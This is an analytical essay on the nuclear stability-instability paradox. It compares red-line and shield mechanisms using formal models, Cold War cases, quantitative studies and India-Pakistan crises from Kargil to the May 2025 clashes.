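Nuclear risk makes war worse for both attacker and defender, so its presence does not by itself imply either mechanism. Schram includes both effects in his model of deterrence. The defender chooses how strong to make its conventional forces, the challenger decides whether to attack, and the defender then either gives way or fights. To prevent an attack, the defender must be strong enough to prefer fighting to giving way and to make fighting unattractive to the challenger. A higher risk of accidental nuclear war raises the strength needed to make the defender willing to fight, but lowers the strength needed to make fighting unattractive to the challenger.

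In a simplified version, both sides value the territory at v, and each loses c per year of fighting. Each year of fighting also carries a small chance n of an accidental nuclear war, in which each side would lose N. An evenly matched conventional war lasts about three months on average. The defender is willing to fight if its chance of winning is at least 1 − v / (c + nN). The challenger does not attack if the defender's chance of winning is at least v / (c + nN). Deterrence requires the defender's chance of winning to be at least the larger of these two figures.

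Let c be 10 and N be 10,000, and let n rise from 0.1 to 0.2 percent a year. If both sides value the territory at 15, the defender needs a 75 percent chance of winning before the rise and only 50 percent after it. The extra nuclear risk deters the challenger, so the defender can rely less on its army. If both value the territory at only 8, the defender needs 60 percent before the rise and about 73 percent after it. Here the extra risk makes the defender less willing to fight for territory it does not value much, and a challenger can exploit this unless the defender's army grows. Schram suggests West Germany as an example of territory both sides valued highly, and crises outside Europe as examples where both cared less.

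In this model, the value of the territory matters as well as the balance of forces. A state judging whether nuclear danger will protect it should consider how much its opponent values the disputed territory. However, Schram assumes that only the defender can build up its forces and that neither side would deliberately launch nuclear weapons over the territory, so the model fits peripheral disputes better than a war that threatens to destroy one of the states.

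A defender may also have options between tolerating an attack and replying with everything it has. *Threading the Needle* (2025) studies conventional threats against nuclear-armed states, which involve a trade-off between military power and the risk of escalation. It argues that a state can coerce a nuclear-armed rival in a crisis only if, among other things, it has a limited conventional option that would succeed without crossing the escalation thresholds it wants to respect. In the earlier example, a smaller reply that gained the defender 30 and carried a 0.3 percent chance of all-out conflict would have a net value of 30 − 15, or +15, even when the full reply was not worth making. To use such an option, the defender has to guess correctly where its opponent's red lines lie.

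Powell (2015), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, applies the same trade-off to the attacker. In his model, a less stable balance, in which each increase in force adds more risk, makes large-scale fighting less likely and small-scale fighting more likely. Snyder's claim is usually put the other way, with more stability producing more fighting below the nuclear level. The apparent contradiction comes from what counts as low-level fighting. When each additional division adds a great deal of risk, a challenger that still wants something will use a small force, but when the balance is more stable, it can use a large one. A study that counted every border incident and every invasion as one conflict each would not show this shift from small clashes to large conventional wars.

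### Opposite advice for governments

For NATO, the red-line mechanism was a reason to make nuclear escalation more likely. Kapur draws the opposite conclusion for new nuclear states that are weak and want to change their borders, and he mentions North Korea and Iran as possible cases. Arms control and confidence-building measures that lower the risk of escalation would remove these states' protection and make limited aggression more dangerous for them.

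Kapur acknowledges that lowering the risk also frees the stronger side to act. He expects this to do little harm in South Asia because India was satisfied with the Line of Control and would use its freedom only to drive back attacks. But a lower q makes a full conventional war more likely if the weaker state does attack, whether through miscalculation or because it cannot control its proxies. Conflicts may become fewer but larger. If the stronger state later wanted to take territory, the same policy would have created the conditions for the red-line mechanism.

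War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2020) describes another approach, which favors moderate instability because too little would encourage conventional aggression and too much would invite disaster. If aggression comes from strong states that feel safe, a moderate risk of escalation should restrain them. But in Kapur's account, a moderate risk makes a weak state bold. The approach would create this instability by putting rivals' arsenals at risk. That could reduce a weak state's confidence that its arsenal protects it, but would also give that state a reason to fire early. Whether limited aggression became less likely would depend on which of these effects was stronger.

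### Telling the mechanisms apart

The two accounts make different predictions about a given conflict.

| | Red-line mechanism | Shield mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Who attacks | The stronger side, if dissatisfied | The weaker side, if dissatisfied |
| How the other side replies | It fights with the conventional forces it has | It holds back forces that could defeat the attacker |
| What decides the outcome | Conventional strength | Resolve, meaning willingness to run nuclear risk |
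| What happens as escalation risk rises | Attacks become rarer | Attacks become more common, up to a point, and replies become weaker |

The identity of the attacker is the easiest of these to observe, but it can mislead. A state that is weaker overall may have the advantage in the first weeks or on a particular stretch of border, as Pakistan did. It might then attack expecting its opponent to respect red lines and keep the fighting local, without relying on the opponent's fear of a wider war. The defender's reply helps to separate these cases if there is evidence of why the defender held back. Governments also limit their replies because war is expensive, an ally objects, or the weather or terrain is unfavorable.

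The most decisive test between the accounts is whether attacks become more or less common as nuclear danger rises. Kapur notes that an attack made despite serious nuclear danger does not by itself refute the paradox, because a sufficiently determined state might accept the danger. Leaders' beliefs about the danger are hard to observe, and the usual statistical measures do not record them. Kroenig and Trager, for instance, used data on nuclear capabilities. Their finding that greater nuclear stability goes with more conventional conflict fits the red-line mechanism, but the weapons that made a balance stable might equally have given a weaker state the shield it had lacked.

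Researchers doing case studies can look for leaders' beliefs directly, but they often have to rely on people's memories. Much of Kapur's evidence comes from interviews he held in 2004. In one, former Pakistani prime minister Benazir Bhutto described how Pakistan's leaders had reasoned about Kashmir in 1989, fifteen years earlier.

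## The Cold War record

The American government has declassified many of its Cold War papers, and Soviet, Chinese and Cuban records of several decisions became available after 1991. Historians can use these records, along with interviews, to test the paradox by its timing. If Snyder was right, limited aggression should have been rarer while one side could still hope to disarm the other, and more common once both sides had secure second strikes.

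The dates are rough, because no government could prove that its forces would survive an attack. In the early 1950s the United States had little to fear from a disarming attack, since the Soviet Union had few bombs and few aircraft that could reach America. Soviet forces became hard to destroy only in the second half of the 1960s, when the Soviet Union put hundreds of missiles into hardened silos and sent modern missile submarines on regular patrol. China had no comparable force until the 1980s at the earliest.

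| Conflict | Who had a secure second strike | Who attacked or made the challenge | Combat between nuclear powers' own forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, 1950–53 | United States | North Korea, with Soviet approval | American and Soviet pilots, unacknowledged |
| Berlin, 1958–62 | United States; Soviet force doubtful | Soviet Union | None |
| Vietnam, 1965–73 | United States, then both superpowers | North Vietnam against the South; the United States against the North | Soviet missile crews fired at American aircraft |
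| Sino-Soviet border, 1969 | Soviet Union | China | Open fighting at the border |
| Angola, 1975–76 | Both superpowers | Rival Angolan movements, South Africa and Cuba | None |
| Afghanistan, 1979–89 | Both superpowers | Soviet Union | None |

### Korea and Berlin

North Korea invaded the South on 25 June 1950, ten months after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. The United States had about 300 nuclear warheads and the Soviet Union about five. Stalin approved the invasion and supplied weapons for it, having turned down earlier requests from the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung. According to a Soviet record of their talks in Moscow that spring, he changed his mind because the communists had won the civil war in China and could now help, China and the Soviet Union had signed an alliance, and the mood in Washington was against interfering. Stalin thought the Soviet bomb strengthened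 that mood. He apparently expected even a tiny and vulnerable arsenal to make the Americans more cautious.

Stalin had thought the United States was unlikely to defend South Korea, but it sent troops within a week of the invasion. Both sides then kept to limits that nobody had negotiated. American commanders had orders not to bomb China, even after Chinese troops entered the war late in 1950. Soviet pilots fought American ones over North Korea in aircraft with Chinese or North Korean markings, and stayed away from the front. American officials knew this and kept quiet, partly because they feared that the public would demand a wider war. Truman did not use nuclear weapons. His generals wanted to keep them for a possible war in Europe and saw few suitable targets in Korea, and the prospect of their use alarmed America's allies. The war was limited only from the great powers' point of view,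 since between two and three million people died in it.

The Korean War came too early for the paradox to explain it. This does not refute Snyder, who never claimed that secure arsenals were the only cause of limited war. But it makes the later wars weaker evidence for his argument, because the great powers were already fighting through allies and respecting unwritten limits before either had to fear certain destruction.

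Berlin fits Snyder's argument less well. In November 1958 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, gave the United States, Britain and France six months to withdraw their troops from West Berlin, and he renewed the pressure in 1961. According to Kapur, Khrushchev explicitly used the logic of the paradox in these years, threatening action against Berlin because he thought the Americans would not start a nuclear war over it. Notes from a Soviet leadership meeting in May 1961 record his estimate that the chance of avoiding war was better than 95 percent.

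Khrushchev's argument assumed a nuclear balance that did not yet exist. American intelligence concluded in September 1961 that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 intercontinental missile launchers. The next month, a senior Pentagon official said publicly that American forces could do as much damage after a Soviet attack as the Soviet Union could do by attacking first. By Snyder's reasoning, a vulnerable arsenal should have made Khrushchev careful, and he did act carefully even though he made bold demands. East Germany built the Berlin Wall on its own side of the line in August 1961, and the Soviet Union left the Western routes into the city open. When American and Soviet tanks faced each other at a crossing point that October, both sides withdrew within a day. Khrushchev also dropped his deadline that month. He seems to have believed that he could back down at any point, which would make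 starting a crisis much less risky than starting a war.

### China's attack on a stronger nuclear power

On 2 March 1969, Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, a small island in the Ussuri River that both countries claimed, and killed about 30 of them. A larger battle followed on 15 March. China had tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964 and had at most a few dozen warheads and no missile that could reach Moscow, while the Soviet Union had thousands of warheads.

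By Snyder's argument, China had no reason to feel safe in this position, because the Soviet Union could hope to destroy its arsenal. Soviet officials signaled that they were considering an attack. In August 1969 a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to a Soviet attack on China's nuclear facilities. Chinese leaders took the possibility seriously enough to leave Beijing in October and put their forces on alert. They also agreed to border talks, which began the same month.

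Historians disagree about why Mao ordered the ambush. Some think he wanted to discourage Soviet pressure on the border after the 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia, and others stress his wish to unite the country during the Cultural Revolution. Neither explanation requires that he thought a stable nuclear balance protected him. He probably did not expect the Soviet Union to respond so strongly. The threat of a disarming strike worked much as Snyder's account of an unstable balance predicts, but only after the fighting had started.

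China's restraint afterward also counts against the shield mechanism, in which fear of nuclear escalation holds back the stronger side. The Soviet Union did avoid a large war, but China's huge army and population gave it reason to even without the Chinese bomb. In *No paradox here*, Bailo and Goldsmith (2021) track conflict between the two countries over several decades. Conflict was low between 1949 and 1964, when only the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons, and rose substantially once both did. But it subsided after about two decades and did not differ much from its level before 1949, so whether the record supports the paradox depends on which years are compared.

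### Vietnam, Angola and Afghanistan

The nuclear balance changed during the American war in Vietnam. When American combat troops landed in March 1965, the Soviet Union had a little over 200 intercontinental missiles. By 1970 it had more than the United States, which had 1,054. North Vietnam had no nuclear weapons, so the danger of a wider war came from its two allies. China sent about 320,000 troops in rotation between 1965 and 1969 to run air defenses and repair railways, and Soviet crews helped operate antiaircraft missiles.

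The United States did not invade North Vietnam, and for most of the war it kept its bombers out of a strip along the Chinese border. Lyndon Johnson and his advisers remembered Korea, where an advance toward China's border had brought in a Chinese army. In 1965 China's foreign minister sent word through British diplomats that China would not start a war with the United States, but that American bombing of China would mean a war without limits. The Americans therefore knew one of China's red lines, and they worried more about its army than about its new atomic bomb.

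Greater nuclear security did not lead the United States to fight steadily harder in Vietnam. Its troop numbers there peaked in 1969 and then fell, mainly because the war had become unpopular at home. But in May 1972 Richard Nixon mined the harbor of Haiphong, where Soviet ships unloaded supplies, a step that would have looked reckless a decade earlier. Soviet leaders protested, but two weeks later they received him in Moscow as planned and signed arms control agreements. Both governments had evidently decided that a confrontation in Vietnam need not affect their nuclear relationship, the kind of separation between levels that the paradox describes.

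Angola tests the argument in a place where neither superpower had much at stake. Portugal gave up its colony in November 1975, and three movements fought for power. The United States secretly sent money and arms to two of them, and South African troops invaded to support the same side. The Soviet Union armed the third, and Cuba sent troops to help it. About 36,000 Cubans were in the country by early 1976. Neither superpower sent combat units.

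American officials saw the Cuban intervention in Angola in 1975 as a Soviet adventure. According to Cuban documents, Fidel Castro decided on the main deployment himself in early November, and the Soviet Union gave substantial help with transport only later. The United States stopped because the Senate voted in December to cut off the money, and senators were thinking of Vietnam, not Soviet missiles. Nuclear parity was at most a background condition for the episode.

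The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 was the largest use of force by either superpower after both had secure arsenals. Soviet leaders had refused when the Afghan communist government first begged for troops that March. According to minutes of their meetings, foreign minister Andrei Gromyko argued that intervening would throw away the progress made with the West, including arms control, and others objected that Soviet soldiers would have to fight the Afghan people. By December relations with the West had already deteriorated, and the leaders feared that the new Afghan ruler, Hafizullah Amin, would turn to the United States. Soviet troops killed him on 27 December.

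The Americans respected limits as well. They sent weapons to the Afghan resistance through Pakistan. At first these were mostly foreign-made, so that the United States could deny responsibility, and it began to supply American Stinger antiaircraft missiles only in 1986. Soviet aircraft sometimes struck across the Pakistani border, but the Soviet army did not invade. Jimmy Carter set another limit in January 1980, when he announced that the United States would use military force to keep any outside power from taking control of the Persian Gulf.

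In the published Soviet minutes, the leaders hardly discuss the risk that invading Afghanistan might lead to war with the United States. This fits Snyder's argument, since governments seldom discuss a danger they have stopped worrying about. It fits equally well with the view that the Soviet leaders saw Afghanistan as their own affair and would have invaded under any nuclear balance, as they had invaded Hungary in 1956. The three wars show that secure arsenals were compatible with large interventions in poor countries. Evidence that the arsenals encouraged the interventions would have to include a document in which a leader reasons that parity has made intervention safe, and the records of these decisions contain little such reasoning.

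### Why Europe stayed quiet

The two alliances never fought in Europe, although Western strategists had feared the paradox most there. Kapur argues that this was because the United States saw the danger and removed it. In 1955 NATO had fewer than 25 effective divisions, against 28 to 30 Soviet divisions in Eastern Europe and another 60 to 70 in the western Soviet Union. American planners thought the Soviet army could take most of Western Europe quickly. The remedies were meant to make a Soviet attack either less likely to succeed or more likely to turn nuclear.

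The American, British and French garrison in West Berlin was a trip-wire force. It had about 11,000 soldiers, stationed more than a hundred miles inside East Germany, and could not have held the city for long. Schelling wrote in 1966 that such troops could die in a way that would make it very hard for their governments to stop there. The roughly 300,000 American troops in West Germany and its neighbors could also fight a serious defensive battle, so they served as both a trip wire and a defense.

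The United States had about 7,000 tactical nuclear weapons in Europe by the late 1960s. The pressure to fire them before an advancing army overran them made an unauthorized launch more likely, and from 1962 the Kennedy administration fitted them with electronic locks that required a code. The locks made peacetime safer but slightly reduced the uncertainty on which the deterrent depended.

Washington also tried to make its threat of a deliberate nuclear attack more believable, with smaller nuclear options and the ability to attack Soviet nuclear forces. Kapur explains that a limited strike would spare most Soviet targets, leaving the Soviet Union with something to lose and a reason not to retaliate in full. Many analysts doubted that attacking Soviet forces first would do much to limit damage to the United States.

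NATO combined several of these ideas in its strategy of flexible response, adopted in 1967. It would meet an attack with conventional forces first. If these failed, it would escalate deliberately, perhaps with a few nuclear weapons, with a general nuclear attack as the last step. Conventional defense and the threat of escalation can work against each other. West European governments feared that if NATO could fight for months without nuclear weapons, it would be less likely to use them, and the superpowers might then fight a long war in Europe. These governments spent less on conventional forces than the United States asked, and NATO never said exactly when it would use nuclear weapons.

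Kapur infers from the absence of an invasion that these measures worked. They may have, but if a Soviet attack would have confirmed the paradox and the lack of one shows only that NATO had countered it, then nothing that happened in Europe could have counted against the theory. Barry Posen and John Mearsheimer, among others, also argued that NATO had a fair chance of stopping an invasion without nuclear weapons. If they were right, the Soviet Union had less temptation to invade than Western governments believed.

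The dates offer a somewhat better test. NATO's trip wires and most of its early tactical weapons were in place by the end of the 1950s, so if the paradox was strong, the increase in Soviet security during the 1960s should have made Europe more dangerous. But the serious confrontations over Berlin came before that increase, in 1948–49 and 1958–62. In the 1970s the two sides settled many of the questions behind those crises. They reached an agreement on access to Berlin in 1971, and the two German states recognized each other the following year. The Soviet Union had less to gain from a challenge because it had obtained much of what it wanted by negotiation.

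Both governments may also have learned from fear. Cohen argues that the paradox explains both Cold War Europe and nuclear South Asia through a psychological mechanism, and that it does not lead to challenges to the status quo in the long run. If so, crises should be frequent in the early years of a nuclear rivalry and then decline, which matches the sequence from Berlin and Cuba to the quieter 1970s. Observers could then infer little about a rivalry's third decade from its first.

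### Rules for ships and aircraft

American and Soviet warships often harassed each other. They cut across each other's paths and aimed guns at each other, and aircraft from each side flew low over the other's ships. An American destroyer collided with Soviet warships twice in two days in the Sea of Japan in May 1967, and a year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea after flying close to an American aircraft carrier. In such encounters, a captain who thought he was under attack might have fired even though nobody had decided to start a war.

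The two governments signed the Incidents at Sea agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972, during the summit that followed the mining of Haiphong. Under the agreement, captains had to keep well clear of the other side's formations and could not simulate attacks, for example by pointing guns or missile launchers at passing ships. Each side also had to give a few days' warning of dangerous exercises on the high seas. The agreement did not limit the number or location of warships. Naval officers from both countries met every year to review complaints, usually without publicity, and dangerous incidents became less frequent.

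Unlike trip wires, which raised the chance that a small clash would grow, this agreement lowered it. Harassment declined because the rules covered harassment itself as well as its consequences, although Schelling and Halperin's warning about arms control applies here, since a navy that fears accidents less might harass more. Some harassment continued. In February 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships that had entered waters the Soviet Union claimed in the Black Sea, and the captains on both sides treated the collisions as a diplomatic matter.

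### What the statistics show

A few famous cases cannot show whether nuclear rivals fight more than they would have without the weapons. Quantitative researchers therefore treat each pair of states in each year as one observation and estimate how the chance of a dispute or war varies with nuclear status, holding other recorded factors constant.

Rauchhaus (2009) found support for the paradox. Pairs in which only one state had nuclear weapons were more likely to have militarized disputes and wars than other pairs. When both states had them, the odds of war fell sharply, but the states took more risks in less intense disputes.

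The estimated fall in the odds of war was implausibly large. Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, put it at a factor of about 2.7 million. Even if ordinary pairs of states were at war one year in a hundred, far more often than they really are, a reduction of that size would mean that a given pair of nuclear states went to war about once in 270 million years. By 2010 all pairs of nuclear states together had only about 1,100 years of experience, so no data could have supported the figure. Bell and Miller (2013) had earlier traced it to a computational error by rerunning the original author's data and code.

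Bell and Miller's own analysis used data for 1945 to 2000 and took account of how often each pair of states had fought before both had nuclear weapons. Both the apparent increase in low-level conflict and the significant reduction in war then disappeared. Pairs with one nuclear state did have more low-level conflict, though not more war. Bell and Miller think this happens because a state with nuclear weapons acquires wider interests and gets into disputes with countries it had not fought before. They found little sign that states regularly use nuclear weapons as a shield for attacking stronger opponents, the behavior Kapur attributes to Pakistan.

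*Does the Bomb Really Embolden* reanalyzes the data behind that result and reports that the emboldening effect depends on including every pair of states and pooling them as though they were alike. With methods that allow for differences between pairs, the effect is not robust, and the evidence for deterrence is stronger.

Kroenig and Trager's test, described earlier, covers only pairs of nuclear states. Under its main measure, a balance is stable if each state has missile submarines, or missiles or bombers with the range to reach the other's capital. But weapons with that range may not survive an attack, as Wohlstetter's example of the ten bombers showed. By this measure, the United States and the Soviet Union would already have had a stable balance during the Berlin crisis.

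Kroenig and Trager also tried a stricter measure, which codes a balance as unstable if one state owns more than 75 percent of the pair's warheads. *The Shadow of the Conventional Past* reports that the United States had 11 times as many warheads as the Soviet Union in 1962, which is about 92 percent of the total, so the same crisis would count as unstable. The same event can therefore provide different evidence about a theory of secure second strikes, depending on how the researcher codes it. Early and Asal (2018), in *Nuclear weapons, existential threats, and the stability-instability paradox*, similarly object that most studies ignore how far one nuclear state can threaten another's existence.

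### Rivals fight anyway, and there are few of them

States often build nuclear weapons because they have dangerous enemies. Nuclear pairs would then include many rivals that would have clashed anyway, and a simple comparison would wrongly attribute their conflict to the weapons. Averages for 1954 to 2010 illustrate this problem. To calculate them, Bailo and Goldsmith scored each pair's conflict in each year from 0 to 6, based on the type of force and the number of deaths.

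| Pairs of states | Number of pairs | Average conflict score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither has nuclear weapons | 13,813 | 0.01 |
| One has nuclear weapons | 1,627 | 0.04 |
| Both have nuclear weapons | 44 | 0.25 |

The average conflict score of nuclear pairs is about 25 times that of nonnuclear pairs, but 25 of the 44 nuclear pairs had no conflict. Many of those were allies, such as Britain and France. Five pairs account for roughly 85 percent of the conflict among nuclear states when each pair's average score is multiplied by its number of years. They are India and Pakistan, the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia), the United States and China, the United States and Pakistan, and the Soviet Union and China. The nonnuclear pairs are also a poor comparison, since most of them, such as Tanzania and Turkey, had neither a quarrel nor an easy way to fight.

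Bailo and Goldsmith tried to make a fairer comparison using a method called synthetic control. For each pair of nuclear states, they looked for a weighted mixture of other pairs that had a similar history of conflict up to the time both nuclear states had the weapons. They used this mixture to estimate how much conflict there would have been if the two states had not both had nuclear weapons. For India and Pakistan, the mixture was 57 percent Egypt and Israel, 32 percent Greece and Turkey, and small shares of two Latin American pairs. After 1990, the year they use for Pakistan's nuclear capability, actual conflict rose sharply while the estimate barely changed.

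The other two pairs that could be tested did not fit the paradox. Conflict between China and India stayed close to the estimate after India became a nuclear power in 1988. Conflict between the United States and North Korea was below the estimate after 2006, although the data for that period cover only four years. The method also depends on the mixture of pairs used for comparison, and Greece and Turkey, two NATO allies, make up about a third of it in each case.

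The method could not be applied to the Cold War superpowers because both had nuclear weapons before the data began in 1954. In a plain graph, conflict between the United States and the Soviet Union rises after the United States built the bomb in 1945, shows no further clear jump after the Soviet test of 1949, and eventually declines substantially. The graph for the United States and China looks similar. The paradox predicts that the rise would come later, when both arsenals became secure.

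These studies may have missed an effect on proxy wars. A standard dispute dataset records threats and uses of force by one state against another, so American weapons in Afghan hands may not count as American conflict with the Soviet Union. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, added a measure of indirect conflict and found that pairs of nuclear states were significantly more likely to engage in it. They think earlier results were so mixed because studies left this kind of conflict out. Their finding fits Korea, Vietnam, Angola and Afghanistan better than a count of direct clashes does. But the United States and the Soviet Union also had the money, arms industries and ideological motive to take sides in wars everywhere, and a new measure of conflict does not by itself separate the effects of those causes from the effect of nuclear weapons.

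Higgins reexamined the evidence on who prevails in nuclear crises in *Survivability not superiority*. Higgins warns against strong conclusions because the dataset is small and a few coding decisions change the results, but finds that states with an assured second strike were consistently more likely to win. That would give a secure state a reason to press harder in a crisis, though it doesn't show whether secure states start more crises.

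### The case that nuclear weapons hardly mattered

Mueller, in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), rejects the assumption behind most of this debate, that nuclear weapons kept the superpowers from fighting each other. He argues that leaders who had lived through the Second World War would have dreaded another even without hydrogen bombs. The United States and the Soviet Union had won that war and were broadly content with its results, and Soviet doctrine held that communism would spread through revolutions, not through an attack on the West. Mueller compares the extra fear that nuclear weapons add to the difference between jumping from a fiftieth-floor window and a fifth-floor one, since the higher jump is more frightening to think about but few people who want to live would try either.

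If Mueller is right, the stability that the paradox attributes to nuclear weapons would have existed without them. His argument explains why the great powers avoided a general war over Korea, when the Soviet Union had only a handful of bombs. It explains the Berlin and Cuban crises less well, because leaders then talked specifically about nuclear war and feared that it might start by accident. Mueller can answer that the prospect of a conventional third world war would have frightened them enough. No experiment can settle this, although the fear of conventional war that his explanation relies on should fade as the generation that remembers 1945 dies, while fear of nuclear weapons need not.

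Limited wars can also occur without nuclear weapons. In the Spanish Civil War of 1936–39, Germany and Italy backed one side and the Soviet Union the other. *Deterrence Without Peace* uses that war as a pre-nuclear baseline and argues that nuclear weapons made proxy wars more frequent and more severe and drew the outside powers in more deeply, with Korea as an early case. Germany invaded the Soviet Union two years after the Spanish war ended, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union backed opposite sides in proxy wars for four decades without going to war with each other.

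## India and Pakistan from 1999 to 2026

India and Pakistan were the only pair in Bailo and Goldsmith's test that clearly fought more than expected. They have had six serious crises since both tested nuclear weapons, enough to check the red-line and shield accounts against events that happened after those accounts were written.

India and Pakistan fought three wars before either had nuclear weapons, in 1947–48, 1965 and 1971. The first two were over Kashmir, which has a Muslim majority. According to Ganguly's *Nuclear Stability in South Asia*, India regards its hold on Kashmir as proof that it is a secular country, while Pakistan, founded as a homeland for the region's Muslims, considers itself incomplete without Kashmir, so neither government could easily bargain away its claim.

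India won the 1971 war decisively, East Pakistan became Bangladesh, and for almost two decades Pakistan stopped challenging India over Kashmir. Kapur (2008), in *Ten Years of Instability in a Nuclear South Asia*, gives several reasons why Pakistan resumed. A revolt broke out in Indian-held Kashmir in 1989, and the war against the Soviet army in Afghanistan had shown how outside support could sustain one. Pakistani leaders hoped that foreign governments would take more interest in Kashmir after the Cold War, and they were close to having nuclear weapons. Benazir Bhutto, who was prime minister at the time, told Kapur that India could not have replied with a conventional war because "it would have meant suicide". India and then Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998.

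### Kargil, 1999

In late 1998, Pakistani soldiers disguised as local militants crossed the Line of Control and occupied mountain positions up to 12 kilometers inside Indian-held territory, near the town of Kargil. From there they could threaten the road that supplied Indian troops in northern Kashmir and on the Siachen Glacier, which Pakistan also claims. India discovered them in May 1999 and retook the peaks one at a time with infantry, artillery and aircraft. It kept its forces on its own side of the line, although crossing it would have made the task easier. On 4 July Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, agreed in Washington to restore the line, and the last Pakistani troops withdrew that month. More than 1,000 soldiers died.

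Jalil Jilani, a former senior official in Pakistan's foreign ministry, told Kapur that the 1998 tests had made his government more willing to challenge India, because they ensured there would be "no major war". He added that fighting between two openly nuclear states would draw foreign diplomats into the Kashmir dispute. Pakistani officers also believed that India would find the heights almost impossible to retake. Bhutto said the army had offered her a similar plan in 1989 and 1996. Nuclear protection made it look feasible to her generals, but she rejected it because she judged that Pakistan lacked the political and diplomatic strength to benefit from a military success.

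V. P. Malik, who commanded the Indian Army during the Kargil war, told Kapur that the government stayed behind the Line of Control mainly to win foreign support. India began winning by early June, so the army never needed to ask for permission to cross. Malik said that if the fighting had gone badly, India would have crossed despite Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Brajesh Mishra, then national security adviser, agreed that the cabinet would have considered it. On this evidence, the Pakistani planners were right to expect Indian restraint but partly wrong about the reason for it.

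There are reasons to discount these interviews. Officials who have won a war have little reason to admit that the enemy's weapons frightened them, and Malik was talking about a crossing in the mountains, not an invasion of Pakistan's heartland. In 1965 India answered a Pakistani offensive in Kashmir by invading Pakistani Punjab and advancing toward Lahore, but it launched no such invasion in 1999.

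### A mobilization that failed, and Mumbai

On 13 December 2001, five gunmen attacked the Indian parliament in Delhi and killed nine people. India blamed two Pakistan-based militant groups, Lashkar-e-Taiba and Jaish-e-Mohammed, and sent about half a million soldiers to the border. Pakistan mobilized in reply. India's main attacking formations needed about three weeks to reach the border from their bases deep inside the country. By then Pakistan's military ruler, Pervez Musharraf, was under heavy American pressure, and on 12 January 2002 he promised to stop militants from operating from Pakistani soil.

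The risk of war rose again on 14 May, when gunmen killed more than 30 people at an army camp in Kashmir, many of them soldiers' wives and children. India prepared a larger offensive, and the United States and Britain advised their citizens to leave. American diplomats then obtained a further promise from Musharraf, and the armies withdrew in October. India had lost several hundred soldiers to mines and accidents without fighting a battle.

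On 26 November 2008, ten Lashkar-e-Taiba gunmen landed in Mumbai by boat from Karachi. Over three days they killed 166 people at two hotels, a railway station, a Jewish center and other places. India did not attack Pakistan. Shivshankar Menon, India's foreign secretary at the time, later wrote that he had first favored a visible military reply, but that the government concluded it had more to gain by not attacking.

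### Cold Start and the Nasr missile

After 2002, Indian officers looked for a way to fight a quick, limited war. In 2004 they described a plan that became known as Cold Start. Instead of three large corps that took weeks to assemble, about eight smaller groups of tanks, infantry and artillery would enter Pakistan within a few days, before foreign governments could intervene. Each would seize a shallow strip of territory that India could later trade for concessions. The army first publicly acknowledged the doctrine in 2017, and analysts doubted that the army had the equipment to carry out the plan.

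The plan required India to guess where Pakistan's red lines lay. In an interview published in 2002, Khalid Kidwai, the general who ran Pakistan's nuclear planning staff, had described four. Pakistan might use nuclear weapons if India conquered a large part of its territory, destroyed a large part of its land or air forces, strangled its economy or pushed it into political collapse. He did not define "a large part", so an Indian commander advancing 30 kilometers could not be sure of staying below the limit.

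Pakistan tried to deter even limited attacks. In April 2011 it tested the Nasr, a truck-launched missile with a range of about 60 kilometers that can carry a small nuclear warhead against an advancing tank column. It later called its policy "full-spectrum deterrence", meaning that nuclear weapons would deter small attacks as well as large ones. The Nasr serves the same purpose as NATO's short-range nuclear weapons did in Europe, and it shares their weakness of having to stay close to the front. Pakistan would probably also have to fire it at targets on its own soil. India had announced in 2003 that it would answer any nuclear attack with massive retaliation. Nobody can be certain that India would destroy cities in response to the loss of a tank regiment, and Pakistan exploits that doubt.

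In terms of the shield mechanism, Nasr raised the chance that a ground invasion would become nuclear. It did not raise that chance for a raid by a few dozen commandos or a missile fired from Indian airspace, which were the forms India's later replies took.

### The raids of 2016 and the air strikes of 2019

Gunmen killed 19 Indian soldiers at an army base in Uri, in Kashmir, on 18 September 2016. Eleven days later India announced that its special forces had crossed the Line of Control overnight and attacked sites where militants were preparing to infiltrate Indian territory. Indian troops had made small crossings before, but the government had not publicized them. Pakistan denied that the raid had happened and said that two of its soldiers had died in ordinary cross-border fire. The denial helped both governments, since India's could tell voters that it had acted and Pakistan's had no raid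 to avenge.

On 14 February 2019 a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police at Pulwama in Kashmir. On 26 February Indian aircraft bombed what India called a Jaish-e-Mohammed training camp near Balakot, in undisputed Pakistani territory, the first such air strike since 1971. India claimed to have killed many militants, but satellite photographs showed little damage.

Pakistan replied the next day by dropping bombs near Indian military positions in Kashmir. In the air battle that followed, it shot down an Indian fighter and captured the pilot. Indian air defenses shot down one of their own helicopters by mistake, killing six airmen and a civilian on the ground. According to later press reports, India threatened to fire missiles that night and Pakistan threatened to fire more in return. Pakistan released the pilot on 1 March and the crisis ended. Schelling's theory relies on accidents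 like the loss of the helicopter, although in this case India knew, or soon found out, that it was to blame.

### Four days in May 2025

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 civilians, most of them tourists, in a meadow near Pahalgam in Indian-held Kashmir. Survivors said the attackers singled out Hindu men. A little-known group called the Resistance Front claimed responsibility and then withdrew the claim. India said the group was a cover for Lashkar-e-Taiba. Pakistan denied involvement and asked for an impartial investigation.

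India published little evidence for its accusation. According to the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), an early reconstruction by the political scientist Christopher Clary, most foreign governments accepted the accusation anyway because of Pakistan's long record of supporting such groups. Rabia Akhtar, who argues Pakistan's side in the Belfer Center's *Escalation Gone Meta*, objects that India habitually blames Pakistan for Indian security failures. The disagreement also matters for the theory, because if nobody in the Pakistani state ordered or permitted the attack, it cannot be an example of a government using its nuclear weapons as a shield.

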